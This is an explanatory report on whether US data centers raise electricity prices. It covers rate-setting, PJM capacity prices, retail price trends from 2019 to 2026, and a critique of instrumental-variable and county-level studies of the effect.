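# Data centers and electricity prices in the United States: observed rates, forecasts, power contracts and new supply

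## What makes up an electricity price and how new demand changes it

A data center is a building that houses servers, data storage and network equipment, along with the machinery that cools them. Technology companies are building more and bigger ones, largely for artificial intelligence, and most draw power from the same grid as homes, shops and factories. Utilities, regulators and residents disagree about how this affects other customers' electricity bills.

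In the states where data center demand grew most between 2019 and 2025, average electricity prices generally fell in real terms, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory research that Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt (2026) summarize for Congress in *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*. But PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and Washington, D.C., also pays power plants for promising to be available at times of peak need, and that price has risen sharply. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara, 2026) reports an increase from $29 per megawatt-day for 2024 to about $333 for 2027. Both can happen at once because of how electricity prices form.

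### The parts of a price

The retail price of electricity is the total amount end customers are billed divided by the kilowatt-hours they buy. It averaged 13.63 cents per kilowatt-hour across the United States in 2025, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Factors affecting electricity prices*. Households paid 17.30 cents and industrial customers 8.62 cents, largely because factories use a lot of power and take it at high voltage, so each kilowatt-hour costs less to supply. State averages ranged from 8.20 cents in North Dakota to 35.72 cents in Hawaii, where most power plants burn imported oil.

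Most of the price of electricity covers equipment and fuel. The largest part is the cost of power plants. The price also covers transmission lines, which run above 100 kilovolts and carry electricity over long distances, and distribution lines, which bring it to the customer. Regulators also let utilities charge for smaller items, such as help for low-income households.

In some regions, generation has separate prices for energy and capacity. Energy is the electricity a power plant delivers, measured in megawatt-hours, and capacity is its owner's promise to have the plant available at times of peak need, measured in megawatts. A gas plant that runs only on the hottest afternoons sells very little energy, but the grid may fail on those afternoons without it, so buyers pay its owner to keep it ready.

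How these costs turn into a price depends on the state. Beer, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates*, describe two basic models. (Their paper comes from the consultancy E3, with funding from the Data Center Coalition, an industry group.)

In a vertically integrated state, one regulated utility owns both the power plants and the wires. A state commission sets the utility's revenue requirement, the amount it may collect in a year. The commission multiplies the depreciated value of the utility's plants and lines by an approved rate of return, then adds the year's depreciation, fuel, wages and taxes. A hypothetical utility with $6 billion of plants and lines and an approved return of 8 percent would be allowed a return of $480 million. If its other costs were $1.02 billion, its revenue requirement would be $1.5 billion. If it sold 10 terawatt-hours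 (TWh), or 10 billion kilowatt-hours, a year, its average price would be 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Commissions usually revise prices only every few years. Between reviews, extra sales bring the utility extra revenue, and customers may see a lower price only after the next review.

In a restructured state, independent companies own power plants and compete to sell their output. The wires remain a regulated monopoly, and customers still pay for them through a revenue requirement divided by sales, but a market sets the price of generation. Plant owners offer power at a price, and the grid operator accepts offers from the cheapest upward until supply meets demand. Every accepted plant receives the price offered by the last one needed. If a wind farm offers at $5 per megawatt-hour and the last plant needed is a gas plant offering at $40, both owners receive $40. PJM's capacity auction likewise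 pays a common price to the plants it selects.

The two models overlap in practice, since vertically integrated utilities may also trade in the organized markets.

### The average-cost condition

In most markets, more demand means a higher price. Electricity can behave differently because retail prices recover the average cost of a whole system, and much of that cost is for plants and wires that exist already and cost the same however much power flows through them. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, give this as the main reason why new demand can push prices down. The sum is simple:

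*new price = (old cost + added cost) / (old sales + added sales)*

The price falls if the added sales cost less per unit than the present average, and rises if they cost more.

The utility in the earlier example sells 10 TWh a year for $1.5 billion, or 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a data center adds 1 TWh of demand and serving it costs $100 million a year, the utility must recover $1.6 billion over 11 TWh, and the average price falls to 14.5 cents. If serving it costs $200 million, the average rises to 15.5 cents. The average stays at 15 cents if serving the data center costs $150 million, or 15 cents for each new kilowatt-hour.

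Identical data centers can therefore lower the average price in one state and raise it in another. If new plants and lines cost 12 cents for each kilowatt-hour they supply, they would raise the average in North Dakota, where it is 8.20 cents, and lower it in California, where it is above 27 cents. *Win-Win Watts* (2026), a paper from EPRI, a nonprofit research institute that works with electric companies, also concludes that growth is more likely to help in high-cost systems. But EPRI points out that large customers tend to choose places where power is cheap. In those places, new supply is least likely to cost less than the existing average.

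The average price covers all customers, including the data center itself, so it can fall while everyone else's price rises. In the cheap case above, the average fell to 14.5 cents. But suppose the data center pays only 8.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, about the national average for industrial customers. That brings in $86 million against an added cost of $100 million. The other customers have to make up the difference, and their price rises from 15 cents to about 15.1 cents. Existing customers gain only if the data center pays more than it costs to serve.

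The other complication is the choice of baseline. Utilities are replacing old plants and lines whether or not data centers arrive, so EPRI argues for comparing the cost of new demand with what the average cost would have been without it. Suppose our utility's costs were going to rise to $1.8 billion anyway, or 18 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center that adds 1 TWh at a cost of $170 million brings the average down to 17.9 cents. Customers would see their price rise from 15 to 17.9 cents as the data center opened, but without it they would have paid 18 cents.

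### When new demand moves the market price

In a restructured state, new demand can also raise the market price, which counteracts the effect of spreading fixed costs. If the grid operator has to accept a more expensive offer to meet that demand, the higher price applies to all the power in the market, including what existing customers were already buying.

Put the same 10 TWh in a restructured state. Generation, counting energy and capacity together, costs $60 per megawatt-hour (6 cents of the 15), and the other $900 million a year pays for wires and programs. A data center adds 1 TWh, and for simplicity the wires need no upgrade. The outcome depends on where the market price settles:

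| Market price after the data center arrives | Average retail price | Added cost per new kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| $60 per MWh (no change) | 14.2 cents | 6 cents |
| $65 per MWh | 14.7 cents | 11.5 cents |
| $70 per MWh | 15.2 cents | 17 cents |
| $80 per MWh | 16.2 cents | 28 cents |

A rise of about $8 per MWh in the market price, or 14 percent, cancels the benefit of spreading the fixed costs. At $80 per MWh, buyers pay $80 million for the new TWh and an extra $200 million for the 10 TWh they already bought. The $200 million covers no new cost and goes to the owners of plants that would have run anyway. A vertically integrated utility that met the same demand by running an $80 plant it already owned would add only the $80 million, and its average price would fall to about 14.4 cents per kWh.

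The same data center, supplied at the same fuel cost, can therefore lower prices under one set of rules and raise them under the other. The higher market price is meant to make new plants worth building, so Beer and colleagues describe the increase as often temporary, with its size and length depending on how fast new supply arrives. The increase also takes time to reach customers because many buy under contracts signed earlier. PJM's high capacity prices began to show up in new supply contracts in June 2025, according to Rhodium Group, a research firm.

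### Spare capacity, load factor and durable demand

The cost of serving new demand depends first on how much spare capacity the grid has. Planners size the grid for a small number of peak hours, typically on the hottest summer afternoons and coldest winter nights, so it has spare capacity for most of the year. If it also has enough during those peak hours, a new data center adds electricity sales and fuel costs but little else. Otherwise, serving the data center requires new power plants or lines.

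Building new power plants to meet demand doesn't necessarily raise prices. Watten and colleagues distinguish between a brief rise in demand, such as during a heat wave, which the operator meets by running costlier plants, and a lasting one, which leads companies to build new plants. The operator then needs the costliest old plants less often. In their model, average prices fall if the current average price is higher than the sum of two costs: the running cost of the last plant needed, and the cost of adding enough capacity to stay reliable (minus what the new plants save in running costs). They expect this condition was met nearly everywhere in recent years.

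But in the model nothing stops companies from building, and Watten and colleagues warn that limits on supply could reverse the result. EPRI, where two of the three work, is more cautious about the present. It notes that new plants often cost more than old ones that customers have already paid for, that equipment has become expensive, and that federal tax credits are expiring. It also cites a 2024 projection by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees grid reliability, that about half of the continent's grid areas could be short of reserves by 2029. Most of the disagreement about future prices is over how quickly, and at what cost, the industry can add supply.

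A higher load factor (average use divided by peak use) spreads the cost of capacity over more kilowatt-hours. EPRI puts load factor at about 55 percent for the US grid as a whole and 70 to 90 percent for data centers, which run day and night. At $333 per megawatt-day, a megawatt of capacity costs about $121,500 a year. Leaving reserves aside, a customer who needs one megawatt at the peak and has a load factor of 55 percent uses about 4,800 megawatt-hours a year, so capacity costs about 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. At a load factor of 80 percent, the customer uses about 7,000 megawatt-hours and capacity costs 1.7 cents per kilowatt-hour.

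This is an advantage on a grid with spare capacity, but much less of one on a full grid. A data center that never slows down is always running when demand peaks, so it needs its full capacity when capacity is scarcest. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) puts data centers' average use at around 50 percent of the grid connection their developers request, because operators want backup and need to take equipment out for maintenance. A utility that builds lines to match the request therefore builds for about twice the average draw.

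A data center whose operator can cut its use for a few hours adds to electricity sales without adding as much to peak demand. In EPRI's field experiments, clusters of AI computers cut their power by 10 to 20 percent during peak events with little disruption. Lawson and colleagues report that the forecast of Texas's peak demand for the summer of 2026 was 3.7 gigawatts, or 4.6 percent, below the 2025 peak because grid operators can now curtail more data centers to prevent an emergency.

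Finally, the demand has to last. Suppose $70 million of the $100 million it costs to serve our data center goes toward new plants and lines, and the owner closes the building after a few years. The utility still has to recover the $70 million, now from the original 10 TWh, so the average price rises to 15.7 cents, above where it started. Plants and transmission lines can last 30 to 50 years, according to EPRI, but even the longer contracts that utilities now ask of data center owners run for about 15. A project that never opens, or fills up much more slowly than planned, causes the same problem.

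### How much electricity data centers use, and where

Data centers used an estimated 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7 percent of US electricity, according to Smith and colleagues at Berkeley Lab. That is an average draw of about 22 gigawatts. The lab's previous report put the share at 4.4 percent in 2023, up from 1.9 percent in 2018, and the new edition revises the earlier years slightly downward. Nobody collects complete statistics, so Smith and colleagues base their estimates on shipments of servers and chips and on assumptions about how heavily the machines are used.

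Using a different method, the International Data Center Authority, a think tank, estimates that data centers use 256 TWh, or 6 percent of US electricity, according to E&E News in *Data centers’ global power consumption jumps 17%*. Timing may explain some of the gap, since that study covers growth during 2025, but a difference of a third is too large to attribute confidently to one year.

On either figure, data centers' share of electricity use is modest nationally, but it can be much larger locally. Data centers in 15 states accounted for 80 percent of the sector's electricity use in 2024, according to Lawson and colleagues, whose count includes cryptocurrency facilities. Virginia was the only state where data centers used more than 20 percent of all electricity. Seven other states, including Arizona, Iowa and Oregon, could pass that level by 2030 in EPRI's scenarios, according to E&E News'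 *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*.

When a utility in Virginia sells more power, it spreads its fixed costs over more sales, and any saving stays with its own customers. A higher capacity price in PJM can raise bills well beyond Virginia, since the operator's territory holds more than 65 million people. A household in New Jersey may therefore pay more for capacity because of data centers in northern Virginia, even though its own utility gets no extra sales to help cover the cost of its wires.

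## What retail electricity prices have done since 2019

The average retail price of electricity in the United States rose 29 percent, or about 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, between 2019 and 2025 (Wiser, Barbose and colleagues, 2026, *Retail Electricity Prices*). After inflation, the increase was only about 3 percent, according to the July edition of *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026), which Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) produces with the consultancy Brattle. The trade publication Utility Dive (2026) summarized that edition.

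Nearly all of that 3 percent came in 2025. Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues (2025), in *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*, found that prices kept pace with inflation from 2019 to 2024, apart from a bump in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine. In 2025 they rose 2.6 percent in real terms, or about a third of a cent per kilowatt-hour, with increases in 43 states (counting Washington, D.C.). The real price was still 6 percent lower than in 2010.

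Since 2019 the residential price of electricity has risen 33 percent, compared with 26 percent for commercial customers and 27 percent for industrial ones. Consumer prices rose about 25 percent over the same years, so after inflation businesses pay roughly the same as before and households pay about 6 percent more. Residential prices rose more partly because utilities have spent heavily on the low-voltage lines that serve homes, which the largest customers mostly do not use.

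Utility Dive reports that the average share of household income spent on electricity is still near its all-time low. But it has risen since 2023, particularly for the poorest fifth of customers, and a third of households with incomes under $50,000 spend at least 5 percent of their income on electricity.

### The monthly figures for 2026

Prices kept rising in 2026, though household prices rose more slowly as the year went on. The figures below come from the federal Energy Information Administration (EIA). Utility Dive, Steidler's *The Latest Stats on Datacenters and Residential Energy Costs*, and EUCI's *Electric prices jump 9% year over year on rising investments* report the figures through February, and EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026) reports those for August.

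| Month | Average household price (cents per kWh) | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 18.07 | +7.4% |
| November 2025 | 17.78 | +5.5% |
| December 2025 | 17.24 | +6.0% |
| February 2026 | 17.65 | +7.4% |
| August 2026 | 18.16 | +3.4% |
| September 2026 | about 18.17 | about +0.6% |

The last row is calculated from New York's price. EIA released its September data on November 24, and Observer Today's *State electric prices 56% higher than U.S. average* (2026) reports that New York households paid 28.42 cents per kilowatt-hour that month, 56.4 percent above the national average. That puts the national average at about 18.17 cents, about 0.1 cents above the 18.07 cents that EIA first published for September 2025. EIA revises its monthly numbers, so the change could turn out somewhat larger or smaller.

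Weather also accounts for some of the slowdown. August 2026 was hotter than August 2025 in most states, and households used 7.9 percent more electricity. Part of a household bill is a fixed monthly charge, so the average price per kilowatt-hour falls when that charge is spread over more kilowatt-hours.

Prices rose faster for businesses than for households in 2026, the reverse of the pattern since 2019. In August the industrial price was 7.3 percent higher than a year earlier, at 9.64 cents, and the commercial price was 4.3 percent higher, at 14.47 cents. The average for all customers rose 5.1 percent to 14.87 cents, more than the increase for either households or commercial customers. The average rose partly because households, who pay the highest price, bought a larger share of the total while industry bought a smaller one. With the previous year's mix of customers, it would have risen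 about 4.3 percent.

### What moved prices

Price changes since 2019 have many causes, most of them regional. The table gives the size of each cause that researchers have been able to estimate. These estimates cover different places and periods, so they don't add up to a national total. They come from either Wiser and colleagues or *Caught in the Current*, a 2026 Rhodium Group analysis by Donohoo-Vallett, King and colleagues.

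| Cause | Where and when | Estimated effect (cents per kWh) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gas prices | The ten states most exposed to gas, 2021–2023 | 0.9 | Wiser and colleagues |
| Transmission spending | New England, California and PJM, since 2019 | 0.4 to 0.8 after inflation | Donohoo-Vallett and colleagues |
| Hurricane repairs | Three Florida utilities, for 12 to 18 months after the 2024 storms | 1.2 to 3.2 (households) | Wiser and colleagues |
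| Storm repairs | Central Maine Power, 2025 | 2.5 | Donohoo-Vallett and colleagues |
| Wildfire costs | California's three large private utilities, 2019 to mid-2024 | about 4 | Wiser and colleagues |
| State renewable mandates | States that needed new supply to comply, 2019–2024 | 0.4 | Wiser and colleagues |
| Rooftop solar credits | For each 5-point rise in rooftop solar as a share of sales, 2019–2024 | 1.1 | Wiser and colleagues |

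Natural gas caused the sharpest swings. In most organized markets, a gas plant is the last one needed to meet demand, so the price of gas sets the wholesale price of power. Gas prices doubled between the summers of 2021 and 2022, and the average electricity price rose 10 percent in 2022. Exports now tie the American gas price to events abroad. In June 2022, a fire closed the Freeport export terminal in Texas, which had 17 percent of US export capacity. The gas it would have exported stayed in the country, and domestic prices fell 40 percent by July 4.

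Fuel costs reach customers faster at some utilities than at others. NV Energy in Nevada adjusts part of its bill every quarter, and prices in the state fell in 2025 as fuel got cheaper. Oklahoma's largest utility spent more than $1 billion on fuel and power during a 2021 winter storm and asked to recover the money over ten years.

Spending on distribution has climbed more steadily. Donohoo-Vallett and colleagues calculate that private utilities' annual investment in distribution has grown by more than $14 billion, or 35 percent, since 2019. Utilities are replacing old poles and transformers and strengthening lines against storms, and wire, transformers, switchgear and poles cost 50 to 152 percent more than in 2019. Much of this work would have gone ahead without any new demand, so extra sales can help to cover its cost.

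California is an outlier because of wildfires. Its average price rose 6.2 cents after inflation between 2019 and 2024, more than twice the increase in any other state. Wildfire costs, such as insurance, tree clearing and burying lines, made up 1.7 percent of the revenue its three large private utilities were allowed to collect in 2019 and 17 percent by mid-2024. Two Oregon utilities have added wildfire surcharges of 0.6 and 0.7 cents.

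About three-quarters of the growth in large wind and solar plants from 2019 to 2024 happened without state mandates, and Wiser and colleagues found no sign that this growth raised retail prices. State mandates, however, were associated with higher prices, mainly in the Northeast and Mid-Atlantic, where sun and wind are weaker and renewable power costs more than the alternatives.

Rooftop solar raises prices through net metering, which credits households with panels for the power they send to the grid, often at the full retail price. Those households then pay less toward the wires, and the utility has to collect the difference from its other customers. The 1.1-cent estimate is less certain than the others because expensive electricity also leads people to install panels.

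The newest cause is the higher price of capacity in PJM, which began reaching customers in June 2025. By November, average prices had risen 25.9 percent from a year earlier in Washington, D.C., 20.3 percent in Pennsylvania and 18.6 percent in Ohio, the three largest increases in the country, according to Utility Dive. The benchmark price of natural gas also rose 88.5 percent over the year, so capacity charges can't account for all of these increases.

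### Load growth and prices across the states

National averages don't show how prices differed between states where electricity use grew quickly and states where it didn't, which is the comparison most relevant to data centers. In the states where use grew fastest, the average price for all customers fell by more than 1 cent per kilowatt-hour after inflation, according to the LBNL and Brattle data. Prices generally rose in states where use shrank. Between 2019 and 2024, prices after inflation fell in 31 of the 48 contiguous states and rose in 17.

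Wiser and colleagues tested whether this pattern survives once other causes are taken into account. They ran a regression across the 48 states:

*price change, 2019–2024 = constant + effects of seven state characteristics + effect of the previous five years' price change + unexplained remainder*

The seven characteristics are growth in electricity sales, rooftop solar, large-scale wind and solar, renewable mandates, exposure to gas prices, major power outages, and whether the state is California. Together with the earlier price trend, they explain 86 percent of the variation between states, and the model's estimate is within half a cent of the actual change in 38 states. A 10 percent increase in sales was associated with a price about 0.6 cents lower, plus or minus 0.1 cents. Wiser and colleagues repeated the analysis for four earlier five-year periods. The relationship between sales growth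 and prices was negative in all four, but statistically significant in only two.

The national average price was about 13 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024. If sales had grown by 10 percent at no added cost, the price would have fallen by 1.2 cents. A fall of 0.6 cents for the same growth implies that each new kilowatt-hour added about 6.4 cents to the system's costs, which is about half the average price and plausible for a grid with spare capacity.

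The relationship was smaller for households and no longer statistically significant. Wiser and colleagues attribute this to how utilities divide costs, which has tended to favor large customers. Commercial customers also led the growth in demand in this period, so some of the fall in all-customer prices may reflect a change in the mix of customers. For example, a state that sells 5 TWh to households at 15 cents per kWh and 5 TWh to businesses at 9 cents has an average price of 12 cents. If businesses then buy another 2 TWh at 9 cents, the average falls to 11.5 cents, although nobody's price has changed.

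There are also good reasons not to read the result as cause and effect. Large customers tend to choose places where power is cheap, so low prices attract demand as well as result from it. Existing customers also use more when prices fall and less when they rise. Wiser and colleagues argue that this response is weak over five years, and research on electricity demand supports them, but it isn't zero. If customers cut their use by 2 percent for every 10 percent rise in price, a 15 percent real increase would reduce a state's sales by about 3 percent, and it would look as if the fall in demand had raised prices.

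Rooftop solar also complicates the comparison, because it reduced sales from the grid by more than 5 percent in California, Maine and Rhode Island, which all had large price increases. The regression includes solar as a separate variable, but with only 48 observations it is hard to separate causes that tend to occur in the same states. California can't be driving the result, because it has its own indicator variable and the remaining estimates therefore depend only on the other 47 states.

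### North Dakota, New Mexico, Nebraska and Virginia

North Dakota is the clearest case of demand growing while prices fell. Its average price has dropped 7 percent since 2019 before adjusting for inflation, the largest decrease of any state, according to Donohoo-Vallett and colleagues. (They put the inflation-adjusted drop at 1 percent, which can't be right. Consumer prices rose by about a quarter, so the real drop must also have been about a quarter.) New demand from oil and gas producers and other businesses let utilities spread their fixed costs over more sales. But the state also had cheap gas and wind power, and its utilities closed some of their older, more expensive coal plants. Those advantages would have held prices down even without the new customers.

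New Mexico and Nebraska have also had small price increases. Over the five years to October 2025, household prices rose 1.3 cents in North Dakota, 1.4 cents in Nebraska and 2.1 cents in New Mexico, compared with 4.0 cents nationally, without adjusting for inflation (DeCourcey and Saraswat, 2026, *Retail rate trends in the US*). In August 2026, New Mexico's electricity sales were 13.2 percent higher than a year earlier, and its average price was 5.4 percent lower.

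Publicly owned utilities, which have generally raised prices more slowly than private ones, serve all of Nebraska. The three states show that fast growth and low prices can occur together, but each had another advantage. None has had to serve new demand on a crowded grid.

Virginia is a harder test because data centers use more than a fifth of its electricity. Its household price rose 3.1 cents over the same five years, less than the average national increase and almost exactly in the middle of the 48 states that DeCourcey and Saraswat rank. Neighboring Maryland's price rose 6.2 cents. Up to 2024, these changes give little sign that data centers made Virginia's electricity unusually expensive. Steidler, of the Lexington Institute, a think tank, argues that Virginia's household price was still below the national average in December 2025, and that this is strong evidence against blaming data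 centers. But a price level is weak evidence and less informative than the change over time, because a state can start out cheap and become more expensive for many reasons.

PJM's higher capacity prices began reaching new supply contracts in 2025, and only the last five months of the period that DeCourcey and Saraswat studied came after that. Virginia's largest utility, Dominion Energy, owns power plants as well as wires, which shields its customers from part of the increase. Maryland's utilities buy power in the market, so the increase reaches their customers more directly. Any effect that Virginia's data centers have on PJM's capacity price will therefore show up partly in other states, and a comparison of states could understate it.

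### Was 2025 a turning point?

Real electricity prices have risen for long periods only twice since 1960, according to Donohoo-Vallett and colleagues. Prices rose more than 40 percent from 1974 to 1983 and 14 percent from 2004 to 2009. Whether 2025 began a third such period depends on what caused that year's increase.

Storrow (2026), in *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate*, reports analysts' argument that demand from data centers has raised prices. New demand used to lower prices, but data centers are arriving when turbines, transformers and most other equipment have become expensive, so serving them costs more than serving earlier customers did. Demand growth has also accelerated, from 0.2 percent a year between 2010 and 2019 to 1.1 percent a year between 2019 and 2025, and 2.1 percent in 2025 alone, as EUCI reports from LBNL's data. Utilities asked regulators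 for $18 billion in price increases in 2025, more than in any year for decades. Regulators approved 64 percent of the money utilities requested between 2021 and 2025, so more increases are probably coming.

DeCourcey and Saraswat disagree. They work for the consultancy Charles River Associates and wrote their report for the Edison Electric Institute, the trade group for private utilities, which has an interest in showing that its members control their costs. But they rely on public data showing that few of the largest data centers had started running and that prices rose most in California, New York and New England, while companies are building most new data centers elsewhere. They attribute the increases to wildfires in California and to the cost of purchased power in the Northeast. They make an exception for capacity prices in PJM. Sadasivam and Aldern (2026), in *What's behind your eye-popping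 power bill*, an article for the news outlet Grist, also conclude that the cause varies by region and is probably not data centers yet.

The real increase of 2022 disappeared as gas prices fell. If the 2025 increase came mostly from gas, it should disappear the same way. According to EIA, the benchmark gas price fell from $3.79 per million British thermal units in November 2025 to $2.76 in August 2026, the lowest in a year. Wholesale power prices in the East and Midwest were also near the bottom of their 12-month range. Household electricity prices had nearly stopped rising by September, which fits this explanation, although retail prices often lag behind fuel costs by months.

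Other costs will not fall with the price of gas. A utility recovers the cost of a new transformer over decades, and PJM has already set its capacity prices into 2027. The average price for all customers was still 5.1 percent higher in August than a year earlier, and 17.3 percent higher in Georgia. High gas prices probably pushed the 2025 increase above the underlying trend, but grid spending and capacity charges will probably keep some of that increase in place.

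The two explanations also overlap. Data centers add to demand for natural gas, both through the grid and through generators on their own sites. Developers have announced more than 23 gigawatts of gas turbines and engines for these on-site generators. Donohoo-Vallett and colleagues find that proposed data centers are contributing to the shortage of grid equipment. Data centers may therefore contribute to higher household electricity prices by making transformers more expensive, even in states that have no data centers.

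## Studies that try to isolate the effect of data centers

Electricity prices have risen less in states where demand grew quickly, but that correlation doesn't establish how data centers affected prices, because large customers tend to choose places with cheap power. If data center developers do the same, states with many data centers will have low prices even if the data centers raise them, a problem economists call selection bias.

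The bias can also go the other way and overstate the effect of data centers on prices. In an example that Watten and colleagues call speculative, some utilities may connect new customers quickly because they spend more on staff and equipment, which raises their prices, and developers in a hurry would choose them anyway. Counties that got large data centers were also growing faster than other counties before the facilities arrived, according to Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*. A growing county needs substations and lines for its new homes and shops, so its prices could rise even without a data center.

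Researchers cannot observe what electricity prices would have been without data centers, so they use other places or periods for comparison. Their estimates of the effect range from a 3.5 percent fall in household prices to a rise of about 5 percent in the local price of electricity.

### The interstate highway study

Watten and colleagues report the fall in a paper that EPRI published in June 2026. They compared the 48 contiguous states from 2015 to 2024, using household electricity sales and revenue from EIA and data center capacity from the research company S&P Global. Over those ten years, developers added 21.3 gigawatts of capacity, not counting cryptocurrency mines.

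Their method relies on an instrumental variable, or instrument, which is something that makes data centers more likely in some states than in others but does not otherwise affect electricity prices. If such a variable exists, researchers can use only the variation in data centers that it predicts and leave out data centers that were built in a state because of its power prices.

Watten and colleagues chose the length of interstate highway that federal planners drew in each state in 1947. Fiber-optic cables usually run along interstates, and data centers need fiber. The planners knew nothing about data centers or today's electricity prices, so a state with a long stretch of planned highway got an advantage in attracting data centers more or less by accident. The calculation has two steps:

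*predicted data center capacity = a × highway length + controls*

*household electricity price = b × predicted data center capacity + controls*

The controls are population, economic output, household electricity sales, the year, and which of 16 regions the state belongs to. Capacity and price are both on logarithmic scales, so *b* gives a percentage change in price for a proportional change in capacity. (The outcome is technically household revenue with sales held fixed, which amounts to the same thing as price.)

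They estimate *b* at −0.035 and interpret this as a 3.5 percent fall in household prices for each doubling of data center capacity, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.4 to 12.1 percent. This slightly overstates the fall, because a doubling raises the natural logarithm of capacity by 0.69, not 1. The coefficient implies a fall of about 2.4 percent per doubling. A 3.5 percent fall would require capacity to grow to about 2.7 times its original size.

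Watten and colleagues' headline claim is that data centers lowered the average household's electricity price by 6 percent between 2019 and 2024. They get this by multiplying their estimated effect of 3.5 percent by 1.6, the average growth in capacity on their scale. When they repeat the analysis using only 2019 to 2024, the estimated effect is 1.7 percent, which would make the price reduction a little under 3 percent.

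The other tests in the paper are much less favorable to the finding:

| Test | Estimated effect on household prices, per unit of log capacity | Strength of the instrument (F) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression, within regions | −0.1% | none used |
| Ordinary regression, within states | −0.3% | none used |
| Highway instrument, 2015–2024 | −3.5% | 7.9 |
| Highway instrument, 2019–2024 | −1.7% | 21.6 |
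| Highway instrument, year-to-year changes | 0.0% | 96.9 |
| Highway instrument, data centers in neighboring states | +0.7% (not significant) | 0.7 |

The F statistic measures how well highway length predicts data center capacity, and economists often treat a value below 10 as a sign of a weak instrument. Watten and colleagues therefore use a confidence interval that remains valid when the instrument is weak. The interval can still be misleading if highway length affects prices in some way other than through data center capacity.

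The most important difference is between the first and third rows, which both compare states within regions. The estimate that uses the instrument is 35 times as large as the one from the ordinary regression. If the larger estimate is correct, the ordinary regression must have missed most of the benefit because developers favored states where electricity was more expensive than the states' other characteristics would suggest, although developers are usually suspected of seeking cheap power. Errors in the capacity data could explain part of the gap, because they pull ordinary regression estimates toward zero.

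The year-to-year test shows no effect, with an interval from −0.2 to +0.2 percent. Watten and colleagues think this is because data centers take time to lower prices, which would also explain the smaller estimate for 2019 to 2024. That is plausible, since commissions revise prices only every few years. But we would also expect a result of zero if data centers had no effect.

The neighbor test examines whether data centers in one state change prices in neighboring states. Highway length in the neighboring states barely predicts how many data centers they have (F = 0.7), and the confidence interval is unbounded in both directions, so the test can't rule spillovers in or out.

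Watten and colleagues' estimate of the savings barely changed when they controlled for new wind, solar, gas and storage, so they suspect that data centers produce the savings mainly by making fuller use of the wires. They also found that when business demand in a state was 10 percent higher, utilities' revenue from households was about 1 percent lower for the same household sales. They take this as evidence against widespread subsidies from households to businesses, though the result is a correlation and doesn't use the instrument.

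### Could highways affect electricity prices some other way?

The finding depends on highway length being connected to electricity prices only through data centers. Watten and colleagues argue that a 1947 road plan could otherwise affect prices only by shaping where people live and work, and that controlling for population and economic output accounts for this.

The most obvious gap in that argument is that it doesn't account for land. If two states have the same population and output, the one with more interstate highway is usually larger and more sparsely populated. Empty land makes it cheaper to build wind farms and power plants, although it also means more miles of wire for each customer. Terrain could matter too, because the same terrain probably suits fiber, highways and transmission lines. Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026) use fiber routes for a similar purpose in *Data Centers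 and Local Economies in the Age of AI*. They explain in a revised version that fiber companies followed existing corridors, such as railroads, and built where the terrain made long routes cheap.

The design also makes it hard to rule out such differences. Each state's highway length is the same in every year, so the analysis can't include a separate constant for each state, which would absorb permanent differences between them. Instead, it compares price levels among states in the same region. Texas, California, New York and Florida are each a region of their own, so they contribute almost nothing to the estimate. The study compares Virginia only with the Carolinas.

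The published coefficients allow a rough check. An instrumental estimate is the price difference associated with extra highway divided by the difference in data center capacity associated with it. Multiplying the estimate by that capacity difference gives the price difference.

| Period | Link between highway length and data center capacity | Estimated effect of capacity on price | Implied price difference per unit of highway length |
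|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2024 | 1.30 | −3.5% | −4.5% |
| 2019–2024 | 3.02 | −1.7% | −5.1% |

The price difference between states with more and less highway is nearly the same in both periods. The estimated effect of data centers halves because the link between highways and data center capacity more than doubles. The same pattern would appear if states with more highway had electricity that was about 5 percent cheaper for lasting reasons, such as land or terrain, and the calculation counted that difference as an effect of data centers.

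The check isn't decisive. The 2019–2024 analysis counts capacity starting in 2019, so the two links aren't fully comparable. States with more highway may also have had more data centers before 2015, which could have lowered their prices earlier. A better test would be whether highway length predicted electricity prices in the early 1990s, when there were hardly any data centers. Watten and colleagues tried excluding California and excluding 2020, but they don't report this test.

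The paper seems to be good evidence that data centers did not raise household prices much before 2025 in the states that hosted them, but weak evidence that they lowered prices.

It also describes an older kind of data center. Rabb and Banister (2026), writing for the property news site Bisnow, report that developers used to favor places with strong fiber networks near big cities and have since moved into areas that had never had such projects. An instrument based on fiber provides little evidence about those newer sites.

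Watten and colleagues warn that supply limits and short-lived demand could reverse the result. They also note that their comparison of states leaves out nationwide effects, such as a higher price of natural gas. They expect the effect on gas prices to have been small, because power plants serving data centers burned only about 2 percent of the gas the country used in 2024.

### Comparing counties

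In *Why better‑off cities and towns see more benefits from data centers*, Georgia Tech economists Yue and Zeng compared counties before and after their first data center opened with similar counties that had none, and found an increase in electricity prices. Their method, difference-in-differences, assumes that prices in the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. For example, if the price rises from 10 to 11.5 cents per kilowatt-hour in a county with a new data center and from 10 to 11 cents in similar counties, the method attributes the extra half cent to the data center.

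Beer and colleagues compared electricity prices in the three years before and the three years after data center openings between 2010 and 2024. In counties whose utility serves few other counties, prices rose by about 5 percent. The increase was 6.6 percent for industrial customers and 3.6 percent each for households and commercial customers. In other counties, the estimates were weaker or not statistically significant.

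Yue and Zeng see this as a problem of measurement. A utility that serves 30 counties usually charges the same rates in all of them. If a data center in one county raises those rates by 2 percent, prices rise by 2 percent in the other 29 as well, so comparing the counties shows no difference. The effect is visible only where the utility's territory is about as small as the county.

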